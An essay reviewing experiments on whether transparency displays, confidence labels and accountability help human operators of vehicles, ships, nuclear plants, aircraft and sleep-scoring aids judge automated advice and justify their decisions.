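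Students chose the better vehicle on 89% of missions with a recommendation and 85% without. The extra information raised accuracy only when a recommendation came with it. Students who had both were right 91% of the time, roughly 4 or 5 percentage points more than those who had only the recommendation. Students with only the extra information were right 86% of the time, not significantly more often than those with neither.

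This was the opposite of what Gegoff's team had predicted, but the evidence for a difference is weak. The direct test of whether the information helped more with a recommendation than without one was not significant (p = 0.28). The team had also planned to compare the groups separately in each condition, and only one of the two comparisons was significant, which can easily happen when the true benefits are similar. The experiment gives little reason to think that withholding recommendations makes information more useful, but it doesn't establish that information is useless on its own.

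The students seemed to examine the information slightly more closely when they had no advice. They judged its accuracy correctly on 94% of missions without a recommendation and 93% with one, a statistically significant difference but less than one mission in a block of 60. The extra information also raised workload significantly only when there was no recommendation. Students knew they would have to judge the information after every mission, which probably made them check it carefully in both conditions. In ordinary work, where nobody asks operators for that judgment, a recommendation might reduce checking more than it did here.

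Without a recommendation, students correctly judged the accuracy of the figures 94% of the time but chose the better vehicle only 86% of the time. A student who notices a wrong figure still has to correct it and compare the vehicles again, or decide that the error is too small to matter. An explanation can help an operator notice the error without helping with the choice that follows.

The more detailed explanation was also easier to use. Students who saw the full calculation took 15.7 seconds to make a correct decision, compared with 19.9 seconds for those who saw only the final scores, and they reported less workload. Gegoff and colleagues attribute this to the simple symbols in the fuller display. Another reason may be that a final score is hard to check. Someone who sees only that a vehicle scored 15 has to redo the sum to find out whether the system included the rain. If the display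 also shows the rain symbol and "+5", they can compare these with the map instead.

When students had a recommendation, the extra information raised sensitivity and also made them readier to agree, as in the other vehicle experiments.

### Explaining beforehand what the aid takes into account

Operators can also learn about an aid before they use it. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), students steered a ship to avoid another ship, with advice from an aid called Caskade. The navigation rules they learned generally required a right turn, to pass behind the other vessel. Sometimes a left turn was better overall, and Caskade recommended breaking the rule.

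In an earlier version of the experiment, students accepted only 48% of correct recommendations to turn left. This was reasonable, since they had no reason to think that Caskade took the rule into account. For the new version, the researchers added the rule to the program, along with safety and efficiency, and told 72 students about the change. These students accepted 61% of correct recommendations to turn left.

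The explanation gives people better grounds for following the advice. Someone who knows that Caskade has already counted the rule against a left turn can infer that other considerations outweighed it. That would help an operator justify her own command. But the researchers changed both the program and the instructions, and they compared the results with a different group of students from an earlier study. The new advice may simply have been easier to accept. A fair test would use the same program for everyone and randomly assign who is told about the rule.

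Operators can also accept more advice without judging it better. In the new version, students accepted 72% of the correct advice to turn and 68% of the wrong advice. Those averages imply a d′ of only about 0.1, so the students could barely tell good recommendations from bad ones. The 68% is uncertain because each student received only four wrong recommendations. The corresponding figure in the earlier study was 85%, so the students may have improved.

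It is not clear whether the new version made the ships safer. Pharmer and colleagues report in their results that safety improved along with acceptance, but say in the general discussion that the ships' average distances at closest approach were equivalent to those in the earlier study.

### Showing how confident the aid is

Operators can see from a confidence label that the aid may be wrong, but not why. In Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft's experiment, the label was either "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". The researchers told students, accurately, that the aid was right 90% of the time with the first label and 60% with the second. Yet the students with labels did no better overall than those without.

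The confidence labels changed how readily students accepted the aid's advice. When the aid was "highly confident", they accepted more of the correct advice (91%, compared with 87% when it was "somewhat confident") but rejected less of the wrong advice (64%, compared with 74%). Their sensitivity, or how well they told good advice from bad, did not differ significantly.

This shift is sensible, because advice with a 40% chance of being wrong deserves more suspicion than advice with a 10% chance. But even the "somewhat confident" advice was right more often than not, so the label alone was never a good enough reason to reject it. The researchers had hoped the label would prompt people to study the calculation more closely when the aid was less confident. If it had, the calculation display should have been most useful in those cases, and there was no sign of that. However, each student saw only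 five "highly confident" mistakes on each display, so the evidence about them is thin.

Pharmer and colleagues ran a second ship experiment with 56 students, half of whom saw a confidence percentage beside each recommendation. The percentage made no significant difference to how often students accepted correct advice (76% with it, 75% without) or wrong advice (61% with it, 51% without). It also didn't affect their trust in the aid or the safety of their turns.

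The confidence figures may be the cause. On the easiest problems, Caskade showed a confidence of 75 to 80% and was always right. On the hardest, it showed 65 to 69% and was wrong about four times in ten. A student who took the figures at face value would have seen little difference between advice she could safely follow and advice she needed to check. Even without reliable figures, people accepted less advice on harder problems, perhaps because they had learned from feedback that the aid made more mistakes there.

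Confidence figures did better in *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), which asked 272 people online to judge whether individuals earned more than $80,000, given facts such as age, education and working hours. People working alone were right 78% of the time. With suggestions from an AI that was right 80% of the time, they reached 79%. Those who also saw the AI's confidence in each suggestion reached 82.5%, and those who saw its accuracy for similar individuals reached 81.5%.

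The task may explain why confidence figures helped more here. People in the vehicle experiments could find the right answer from the map if they tried, but nobody can work out a stranger's income from a short table, so people had little else to go on when deciding whether to follow the AI. The gains were only about one or two more correct answers out of 40. The researchers tested them against a separately recruited group who worked alone, not directly against the people who saw suggestions without confidence figures.

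Behzad and colleagues also chose the AI's mistakes so that half came with suitably low confidence and half with misleadingly high confidence. People who saw the figures were less likely to follow the low-confidence mistakes than people who saw only suggestions, and more likely to follow the high-confidence ones. The groups' ratings of how well they understood how the AI made its suggestions did not differ significantly.

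### What a correct rejection shows

An operator who rejects wrong advice gets the same credit whatever her reason. In the vehicle task, rejecting the advice means choosing the other vehicle, which is correct whenever the advice is wrong. Suppose the Recommender misses the rain on vehicle 1's path. One operator notices that the rain symbol is missing from the graph, works out that the trip will take 15 minutes and chooses vehicle 2. Another works out the answer from the map without looking at the graph. A third misreads the fuel scores and chooses vehicle 2 by mistake.

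Many participants could take the second route. In practice missions without any aid, Tatasciore's students chose the better vehicle more than 80% of the time. They could therefore catch much of the bad advice by doing the job themselves, which requires understanding the mission but not the aid.

A simple rule about when to distrust the aid can also produce correct rejections. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which an aid advised pilots on dealing with ice on their aircraft. When the aid reported low confidence, it was right only 25% of the time. Some pilots said they always rejected its advice in those cases. This was a good strategy and would have scored well, but the aid's low confidence would have been a poor answer to an investigator who asked why the advice was wrong on a particular flight. The rule also made them reject low-confidence advice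 that happened to be correct.

Conversely, operators can accept wrong advice for good reasons. If an aid displays 90% confidence and its past accuracy matches, an operator with little time has very good reason to accept its advice. One time in ten the advice will be wrong, and the experiment will count her decision as a failure. Sensitivity and bias describe the results of a person's decisions over many cases, so they cannot show whether any one decision was justified.

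A high d′ is still valuable because it shows that the operator has some way of telling when the aid is wrong, and in an emergency that may matter more than whether she can explain it. It is also much harder to get a high d′ than a high quiz score just by reading the display. If d′ rises when researchers add reasons and change nothing else, the reasons have probably helped, though we don't know whether people used them to understand the aid or just to do the sum faster.

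Researchers could learn more by varying where the mistake is. In the Western Australian experiments, anyone who compared the calculation display with the map could see the errors. In Mercado's, the agent went wrong because of outside information, so operators had to recognise that something was missing from a calculation with no visible fault. Giving the same people both kinds of mistake would show whether they had learned to check a graph or what the aid could and couldn't take into account.

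Gegoff's experiment comes closest to asking for a reason, because students had to say whether the information was accurate as well as choose a vehicle. But they answered only by pressing a button marked "Accurate" or "Inaccurate", so a student who wrongly objected to the fuel score would be marked correct if the system had missed the rain. Asking which figure was wrong, and whether correcting it would change the choice, would have taken a few more seconds per mission.

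## Studies with professional operators

Students and online volunteers learn an experimental task shortly before researchers test them on it, whereas a reactor operator or ship's officer has years of training. That training could make explanations more or less useful. An officer who knows the rules for avoiding collisions can judge a system's reason for turning, which a student without that training can't do. But the officer may also be able to work out the reason unaided, like the Minecraft experts whom explanations slowed down.

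Few studies test real users doing their real work. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys in which only about 20% of evaluations of explainable AI tested people, and about 5% tested real users on real tasks. Most studies of professional operators use simulators and at most a few dozen people.

### Nuclear crews, interlocks and a procedure agent

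*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which models a whole plant.

The first two experiments studied the automation of single components, which a plant carries out through many small automatic devices such as controllers, protections and interlocks. An interlock might prevent a pump from starting while a valve is shut. An operator who presses the start button and gets no response then has to find out whether the pump is broken or the interlock is blocking it. The transparent displays made this automation visible, and crews performed better with them in both experiments.

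In the third experiment, an agent took control of the plant and carried out procedures that operators normally work through themselves. The crews had displays designed to let them follow the agent, but the benefit seen earlier did not appear. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that designers should be cautious about extending the transparency principle from components to agents. The Autonomous Squad Member and the vehicle-choosing Recommender are both agents in this sense.

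One possible explanation for the split is where the information appeared. The procedure agent had its own displays, so crews that wanted to follow it probably had to take their attention off the plant. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir also found that results varied with the type of agent and with how well designers had integrated the extra information into the main displays.

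The kind of reason may matter too. When an interlock blocks a pump, the reason is short, local and hard to guess, and an operator who knows it knows to open the valve next. An agent often takes its next step just because the procedure requires it. A licensed crew already knows the procedures, so displaying this reason may add little. The crew would need to know whether the agent has chosen the right procedure, which depends on its diagnosis of the whole plant.

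The experiments can't show which explanation is right, because the automation and the displays changed together. A better test would keep the agent and the information the same and vary only where the information appears, either on the agent's own screen or beside the equipment it is operating. The third experiment may also have missed a real but smaller benefit. Skraaning and Jamieson report gains in "human performance", but that term is broad, and a crew can respond faster to a blocked pump without being able to justify its response.

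A later report, *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020), distinguishes two things that a highly automated plant needs. Comprehensibility means that operators can understand and predict the automation well enough to rely on it appropriately. Traceability means that after a failure, the plant's owner and the regulator can find out how and why it happened. A display that provides one may not provide the other. During an incident, a crew may only need to know that an interlock is holding the pump. Investigators will want to know which signal triggered the interlock, whether the signal was correct, and whether the designers should have allowed it to stop the pump.

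### Navigators reading a collision-avoidance system

The automation studied at sea is usually an agent, such as a collision-avoidance system that monitors traffic and plans its own turns. A supervisor on board or ashore can take over. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret such a system's displays in 16 traffic situations (*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*).

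To prepare the displays, the team began with a goal-directed task analysis, for which they observed and interviewed 11 navigators, according to van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*. *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (2023) describes how they then sorted the information into layers. They reasoned that a supervisor first wants to know what the system has decided, and only then how it got there.

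| Layer | What it adds to the radar screen |
|---|---|
| Decision | The planned track for the next three steps of six minutes each, the current and next course and speed, and "GW" if the ship intends to give way |
| Analysis | The ship on a collision course in red, another relevant ship in orange, the type of encounter, where the navigator's own ship has room to turn, and the factors behind its choice of a safe speed |
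| Input | Every object the system has identified, its type, and the condition of the sensors |

A navigator with only the first layer might see that the ship is about to turn 12 degrees to starboard and give way. The second layer would add that the ship is meeting another ship head-on.

The experiment had four levels of transparency, which differed in how much the navigators saw of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs. It also had two levels of complexity. In simple situations the ship could turn in any direction to avoid a collision, while in complex ones obstacles such as a buoy or another vessel blocked some of its options.

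Navigators had better situation awareness when the system was more transparent, and their workload did not rise. But they took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display also showed its reasoning. Complex traffic lowered awareness, raised workload and slowed navigators down at every level of transparency, except that transparency cancelled out the effect of complexity on level 2 questions, which concerned the system's reasoning.

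Part of the level 2 gain must come from reading the display, as it did with the squad member's icons. But even without the displays, a navigator who knows the rules can usually tell why a ship meeting another head-on in open water turns to starboard. When a buoy blocks the usual turn, the system has to do something less standard, and its reason is harder to infer. That would explain why the displays helped most with complex traffic, and it suggests that experts benefit from reasons mainly when a system acts differently than they would have.

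The workload result is uncertain because an experiment with 34 people could easily have missed a rise of less than about half a standard deviation. The navigators were also interpreting situations without being responsible for a ship. Van de Merwe and colleagues warn against applying the results carelessly to time-critical work, because a supervisor with two minutes to decide may not have time for the extra reading.

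Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, got a more mixed result in a ship simulator. They gave nautical students and licensed navigators several layers of labels, diagrams and simulations, and measured awareness with SAGAT. Participants preferred the layers that supported level 3 awareness. But adding layers did not improve awareness at every level, and participants tended to become passive in their decisions. Passivity is a particular problem for supervisors, whose main job is to step in when the system is wrong. Van de Merwe also worked on this study, so the difference in results is unlikely to come from different ideas of transparency.

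### Why this turn and not another

In the layered displays, navigators see what the system took into account, but they have to work out for themselves why it rejected the alternatives. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, designed a display that shows the proposed route beside the original route and one alternative, such as a turn to port, and gives the main advantage of the proposed route over each.

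The planner gives each route a total cost, φ, by adding seven costs for such things as collision risk, breaches of the collision regulations and departures from the planned course and speed. It then chooses the route with the lowest total. To explain the choice, the software finds the cost on which the chosen route beats the alternative by the largest margin. It translates this into something a navigator can picture, such as how close the ship will pass to another vessel.

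Here is an invented example with the costs combined into three groups.

| Cost | Proposed starboard turn | Alternative port turn |
|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 2 | 6 |
| Breaking the regulations | 0 | 3 |
| Leaving the planned course and speed | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 10 |

The starboard turn's largest advantage is in collision risk (6 − 2 = 4), so the explanation would be that it passes farther from the other vessel. This is true, and it comes from the figures the planner used, but it leaves out the penalty for breaking the regulations. Without that penalty, the port turn's total would have been 7 and the planner would have chosen it. The explanation also leaves out the large detour that nearly made the planner choose the port turn. An officer who repeated the explanation to an inquiry would be giving a correct but incomplete account, and would not know how close the decision had been.

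The researchers deliberately left things out of the explanations to avoid overloading the supervisor. The software also explains the ship's first turn in advance, after simulating the traffic ahead in five-second steps to find where the ship will need to make it. Explaining the turn early is sensible because navigators need longer when they see reasons.

Four experienced marine officers tried the display in four simulated encounters, two with a single vessel and two with several. They had to accept or decline the proposed manoeuvre in each encounter, and afterwards filled in a questionnaire. Jose and colleagues conclude that the explanations support understanding of the system's objectives and are highly valuable when several vessels are involved, but can add to workload. They suggest showing the explanations on demand or only in certain situations.

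That is useful advice for a prototype, but the study mainly asked officers whether they found the explanations helpful, so it has the usual weakness of self-ratings. The researchers also hand-picked the alternative routes based on what a seafarer was likely to ask about. In service, an officer may want to compare a route that nobody anticipated.

### Aircrew whose automation adapts to them

An agent that changes how much it helps is especially likely to confuse people. In *Transparency for a Workload-Adaptive Cognitive Agent in a Manned–Unmanned Teaming Application*, Roth, Schulte and colleagues (2020) studied one that supports a helicopter crew. Brand and Schulte (2021) describe such an agent as an additional, artificial crew member. The crew fly a helicopter simulator and direct several uninhabited aircraft from the cockpit. The agent estimates their workload and their current and upcoming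 tasks, and uses these estimates to adjust how much of the work it takes on.

If the crew don't know why the agent has stepped in, they may have to investigate the intervention itself. Roth's team used the SAT model to make the agent's behaviour transparent, both when it helped manage the aircraft's systems and when it planned missions with the crew. Situation awareness and performance improved. Brand, Ebersoldt and colleagues had also found better awareness in an earlier experiment, reported in *Design And Experimental Validation Of Transparent Behavior For A Workload-Adaptive Cognitive Agent* (2018).

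These results are evidence against a simple rule that transparency works for components and fails for agents. The helicopter agent is at least as independent as the one that carried out nuclear procedures. One difference that could matter is that its interventions depend on the crew's workload, so knowing the mission would not be enough to predict them. The two helicopter experiments are not fully independent evidence, because they share several researchers and the earlier team included Jessie Chen, who led the development of the SAT model. In both experiments, people also saw the agent as more human-like when it was transparent, which is not obviously an advantage in a machine that someone has to supervise.

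*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) reports a US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory study of 24 Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours. The aviators did four tasks at once on a desktop computer, including tracking a target and managing fuel. When a model's estimate of their workload crossed an upper threshold, the automation either took over a task (a forced handoff) or suggested that the aviator hand one over (a voluntary handoff). In half the trials, a panel showed the aviators the workload estimate and the thresholds, which make up the actual rule behind the system's behaviour.

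The researchers conclude that the panel raised workload and reduced both comprehension and projection, and they recommend hiding it by default in demanding flight. Their averages support only part of this. SAGAT scores in the table run from 0 to 1. The researchers reversed the multitasking score for their analysis, but the table shows it in its original direction, with higher values for better performance.

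| Average result | No panel, forced | No panel, voluntary | Panel, forced | Panel, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (level 1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension (level 2) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (level 3) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| NASA-TLX workload | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |

Comprehension was indeed lower with the panel (about 0.70 compared with 0.78), but projection was more than twice as high (0.63 compared with 0.29) and multitasking was better. Self-rated workload hardly changed. The error is probably in the interpretation rather than the averages, because the statistical model that distinguishes the two displays also associates high projection scores with the panel. The researchers seem to have confused the direction of some of their scores.

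These results still don't show that the panel helped aviators understand the automation. Two of the questions could be answered without knowing why the system would take over a task. One, a projection question, asked how many seconds remained until the next request for a workload rating, which came every 30 seconds whatever the automation did. The other, a comprehension question, asked which tasks had been automated in the previous round. People tend to remember a switch they pressed themselves, which may be why voluntary handoffs produced much higher comprehension scores than forced ones.

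### Checking a computer's reading of sleep recordings

Professionals outside control rooms and cockpits often use AI to check long records. Kraft and colleagues studied eight professionals who score sleep recordings. Part of their job is to mark arousals, brief disturbances visible in the brain's electrical activity that help doctors diagnose conditions such as sleep apnoea. The work is slow, and experts often disagree.

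The scorers worked without help, with a black-box aid that only marked likely arousals, and with a transparent aid. Each scored about 12 hours of recordings. They received some of the assistance from the start and some only after they had scored a recording, as a check on their work.

The transparent aid showed its confidence and the threshold at which it would report an arousal. For each event, it also showed which recorded signals had contributed most to its decision, over a 60-second window. A bar chart ranked the 20 signals that mattered most overall.

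When scorers used the transparent aid as a later check, their accuracy on individual events was about 30% better, at the median, than with black-box assistance. Transparency and later checking both slowed scoring, and most participants preferred to have the aid from the start, which was faster. Seven of the eight said they were willing to use the system with minor changes or none.

A plausible reason for the gain is that scorers who have already made up their minds use the aid's reasons to examine disagreements, while those who see its marks first may simply accept them. The experiment doesn't establish this. It measured accuracy, time, trust, comfort and how plausible people found the explanations, but it didn't test whether scorers understood the aid. They didn't have to predict which event it would mark next or explain why it had marked one.

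Several features of the transparent aid could have produced the improvement. A scorer could use the confidence figure to decide which events to recheck and ignore the signals. The explanations also showed only the signals that counted towards an arousal. This keeps the explanations simple, but a false alarm then comes with only supporting evidence.

The main comparison between aided and unaided scorers measured both against the clinical standard that the developers had used to train the AI. People who follow an AI will agree more with the standard it learned, whether or not that standard is right. Kraft and colleagues were aware of this problem and also compared scores with a consensus of several scorers. The developers had set the aid to miss few arousals, even though this meant more false alarms, so a scorer who accepted every mark would have kept the false alarms.

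### Few experts, and simulated danger

With so few participants, even a consistent result can be weak evidence. If an explanation makes no difference, each person is as likely to do worse with it as better. In that case, the chance that at least seven of eight people would change in the same direction is about 7%, so that result would miss the usual 5% standard for significance. The chance that all four people in a group of four would change in the same direction is 12.5%. A study of four officers therefore can't show that a display improves their decisions, though it can reveal that the display is confusing or lacks something people want.

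*Novices as models of expert operators* summarises studies in which students and expert operators used simplified versions of a nuclear control room's interface. The two groups faced comparable mental demands, and the studies concluded that students can stand in for operators when researchers are looking for problems with workload. Students may not be suitable for tests of explanations, because a reason that is new to a student may be obvious to an operator. Studies with experts can also be unrealistic if the task is artificial. The Army aviators were highly experienced, but their desktop tasks gave them little chance to use what they knew about flying.

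Some researchers have run studies outside the simulator. In *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), five people took over control of an autonomous vessel during a trial at sea. The researchers interviewed experts who imagined being responsible for ten ferries from a control centre on shore, and grouped their comments by awareness, workload, trust and interface clarity. Such interviews are a good way to find design faults, but comments about awareness don't measure how aware an operator is.

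*The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency* examines the aircraft's two crashes and notes that the research literature lacks accounts of crews' real experience with automation designed to be transparent or invisible. The aircraft's MCAS software could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Skraaning and colleagues cite emails between the developers and the regulator as evidence that the software was meant to be invisible. Engineers in some fields use "transparent" in this opposite sense, for automation that works so smoothly that its user need not notice it.

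MCAS was closer to an interlock than to an agent that runs a plant, so the case fits the finding that crews need to see what component automation is doing. Designers can't infer from this case how much to show. An "MCAS active" light might have helped a crew identify what was moving the nose, but an explanation of the software's reasoning would have repeated a faulty sensor's false reading. The pilots would have needed a way to check that reading to know that the software was wrong.

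## Can operators state the reasons? Studies of spoken and written justification

After an accident, investigators may ask an operator to explain in her own words what the system did and why she let it continue. In most experiments on explanation displays, participants do much less, such as choosing between two vehicles or picking an answer from a list. In a few, researchers have asked participants to describe how a system makes its decisions, or told them they would have to defend their own decisions.

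### Describing how a game-playing agent decides

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, asked 124 people with no training in AI to work out how an agent played a simple strategy game. The agent controlled a tank and chose which of several forts, towns and other objects to attack. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost them when its own side took damage.

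The agent had learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. For each possible attack, it estimated how many points it would go on to score, and it chose the attack with the highest estimate. The estimate was a sum of six parts:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

where s is the situation, a is the action, and each Q_c is the expected score of one kind, such as points for destroying enemy forts. Suppose that attacking a large fort would bring an expected 120 points for damage to enemies and cost 50 for damage to allies, while attacking a small fort would bring 60 and cost 10. The totals are 70 and 50, so the agent attacks the large fort.

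The researchers compared two kinds of explanation. Reward bars showed the six parts of the estimate for every possible attack. Saliency maps highlighted the objects that most influenced an estimate. To make the maps, the software altered one property of an object, such as its size or which side it was on, and measured how much the estimate changed. One group saw the bars, another saw the maps, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither.

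Everyone went through the same 14 decisions. At the end, they described the agent's method in a few sentences, and the researchers marked the descriptions for four main ideas:

- The agent acts consistently (25%).
- It tries to maximise its score (25%).
- It attacks enemies rather than friends (25%).
- It prefers targets that are large (12.5%) and have high health (12.5%).

Answers received a little extra credit for subtler observations and lost some for misconceptions. Two researchers independently coded a fifth of the answers and agreed about 90% of the time. One of them then coded the rest.

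People who saw both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither. The published statistics imply a gap of about 23 points, or nearly one of the four main ideas. Neither explanation alone led to significantly better descriptions than no explanation.

This is better evidence of understanding than most quizzes provide, because people had to produce the ideas themselves. Some may still have been repeating what the display showed them. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent was trying to maximise its score, 36 had seen the reward bars, which the researchers had described as the AI's prediction of its future score.

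The marking scheme also listed the principles that the designers wanted the agent to follow, so it measured something slightly different from the agent's actual reasons. At the sixth decision, the agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health, and one participant who had received no explanation predicted this for that reason. But a participant who stated "it prefers weak enemies" as a general rule about the agent would have earned no credit for the point about health.

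The agent had an unintended flaw. Its reward bars often showed a large expected loss from harming its own side, even when it was about to attack an enemy. During training, the agent had to try out different actions, so it sometimes attacked allies at random and learned to expect those losses. The random attacks stopped when training ended, but the estimates stayed the same. The bars showed these estimates faithfully, yet only eight of the roughly 62 people who saw them showed signs of understanding the flaw. Nobody who hadn't seen the bars did.

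### Sounding like the display

Better descriptions did not reliably lead to better predictions. Before each decision, participants predicted which object the agent would attack. At three of the 14 decisions, those with both explanations were the least accurate group and those with neither were the most accurate. At the sixth decision, for example, one person with both explanations tried to combine the agent's health, which side each object was on and the enemies' health, and chose the wrong target, while someone who simply looked for the weakest enemy chose the right one.

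The bars helped most with the agent's odd habit of ignoring enemy tanks unless there was nothing else to attack. People who had seen the bars did better than the others at all three decisions involving a tank. They could see that destroying a fort was worth more points. Without that information, many people assumed the agent would defend a friendly city, as they would have themselves.

Participants also wrote down why they expected each attack. Anderson and colleagues sorted these reasons by the information they relied on, but did not mark them right or wrong. People who had seen the bars often predicted the next explanation, writing for instance that a target would bring the most damage and destruction rewards. They did this much more often than people with only the maps, but it was unclear whether it helped them predict the agent's choices. The group with only the bars mentioned the current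 state of the game less than any other group.

An operator who learned to talk this way would use the system's own vocabulary and sound well informed at an inquiry, and her account might well be right. But an investigator would have to ask what she had seen on the map, because someone can learn to explain actions in the right style while paying less attention to the situation.

### Feeling able to explain

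People often overestimate how well they understand a device until they have to explain it, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested whether people who read explanations of an AI system have the same illusion. They ran one study with 40 people supervised by a moderator over video, and another with 107 unsupervised online workers.

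Participants acted as lenders on a loan website. A program estimated each applicant's risk of missing a payment. A table of 16 applicants used colours to show how each fact about an applicant had raised or lowered the estimate from an average of 32%. For one applicant, having three or more dependents lowered the estimate by 7 percentage points. The program calculated these contributions with SHAP, a popular method that takes the difference between a prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the facts the prediction is based on.

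After exploring the table, people wrote 50 to 100 words about how the program worked in general. They then answered eight questions about what it would predict and saw their results. At each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7.

| Average self-rating | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | Not tested | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
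| After writing their own explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The supervised group became less confident after writing an explanation. The online workers showed no significant drop in confidence at that point. Their ratings fell only when they saw how many predictions they had got wrong, and they then rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanations.

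Chromik and colleagues think that writing an explanation corrects people's confidence only if they put effort into it. This fits the time each group spent on their explanations, which was about 11 minutes for the supervised group and about seven for the online workers. If they are right, operators whose organisation makes them type a reason into a box before continuing will usually do so without much reflection.

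Both groups did poorly, averaging 2.85 and 2.66 correct answers out of eight, while guessing would have produced about 1.86. Everyone who took the test had seen the explanations, so we can't tell from the scores how much the explanations helped. The researchers also did not score the written accounts, so we can't tell whether the people who wrote good ones made better predictions.

Six of the supervised participants thought aloud as they worked, and their comments suggest why the accounts could go wrong. The colours explained each applicant's result accurately, but only one applicant at a time, so people had to generalise. They remembered striking cases and built false rules from them, for example that self-employed people in rural areas were a high risk, while missing that another fact, such as gender, had also affected the result.

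### Explanations with nothing in them

If people judge an explanation by whether it feels sufficient, an empty one might satisfy them. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, using a mock nutrition app and 30 people split equally into three groups. One group received no explanations. Another received real ones, for example that the app used age, weight and height to calculate calorie needs. The third received sentences worded like explanations but with almost no content, such as that the app needed these details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

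Eight of the ten people given empty explanations agreed that they understood how the algorithm had processed the data and reached its results, compared with six of the ten given real explanations and two of the ten given no explanation. Trust ratings were also similar for real and empty explanations, and generally lower with no explanation.

The participants had to choose meals for their mother, whose least favorite food is salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, compared with four people in each of the other groups. When the researchers asked for reasons, the four with real explanations cited the app's high certainty. The four with empty explanations said they wanted the best result for their mother and gave the app's recommendation more weight than her tastes.

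Unusually, people in this study stated the reasons for their own decisions, and the second group's reasons were weak. The app had told them that the recommendation would work best "since it was calculated by the algorithm". But that sentence also promised the best result, which is a substantive claim about the meal, so the promise may have persuaded them. The groups were also very small, and a difference as large as none versus four out of ten would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

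Bad explanations sometimes fail to persuade people. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people doing an image-recognition task underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Participants who were given plausible explanations that did not reflect how the AI worked tended to go with their own intuition.

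The results probably differ because people could check some explanations but not others. Anyone can see when the highlighted region of a picture is irrelevant, and most people have opinions about pop songs, but few can judge how an app should calculate a diet. Operators are most vulnerable to empty explanations when the system uses information they have no other way of getting.

### Expecting to answer for a decision

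An organisation can tell operators that they will have to give an explanation themselves, instead of improving the one the system gives. The hope is that people who expect questions will check the system more carefully, which should reduce automation bias, the habit of relying on automated advice instead of looking for information and thinking about it. It can cause omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the automation didn't report it, and commission errors, in which they follow automated advice without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

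It can be common for people to miss events that an automated aid fails to report, and to follow the aid when it is wrong. In one experiment that Skitka describes in *Automation*, 80 students did a simulated flight task, half of them with an aid that told them when to respond to events. The aid failed to report six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while those without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave wrong instructions, and students followed them 3.92 times on average. The researchers had told them that the aid was fallible and that their gauges were always accurate, so anyone who followed the aid against the gauges would have had trouble defending the decision.

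Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people made fewer errors of both kinds in a similar task when they expected to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to identify targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors, but not among students who were accountable for their performance.

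Professional pilots responded differently. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in simulated flights. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. Pilots already answer for their flights, so a researcher's instruction may have added little. The link between feeling accountable and performing better comes from an unplanned analysis, and it may exist only because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

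Expecting an interview may change what people do without making them feel more prepared to justify it. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, had 40 people play a game in which they could share resources with an AI agent. He told half of them that an interview would follow and the other half that he was not collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how much they shared and in the player's and agent's scores, but not in how prepared they said they were to justify their decisions.

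León, Chiou and Wilkins (2021) attribute the extra sharing to accountability in *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, a journal article that appears to cover the same experiment. Another possible explanation is that people who believe nobody is recording a game may not try very hard. In a fairer comparison, the researchers would tell both groups that the game was being recorded but mention an interview to only one.

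Wilkins measured how ready people felt to give reasons but did not assess the quality of those reasons. The flight and combat experiments counted errors. Their results are evidence that accountability can make people check more, which would give them better grounds for their decisions, but a student who expected an interview could also have avoided an error by luck. Researchers could hold the interview and score the answers to find out whether participants can justify their decisions.

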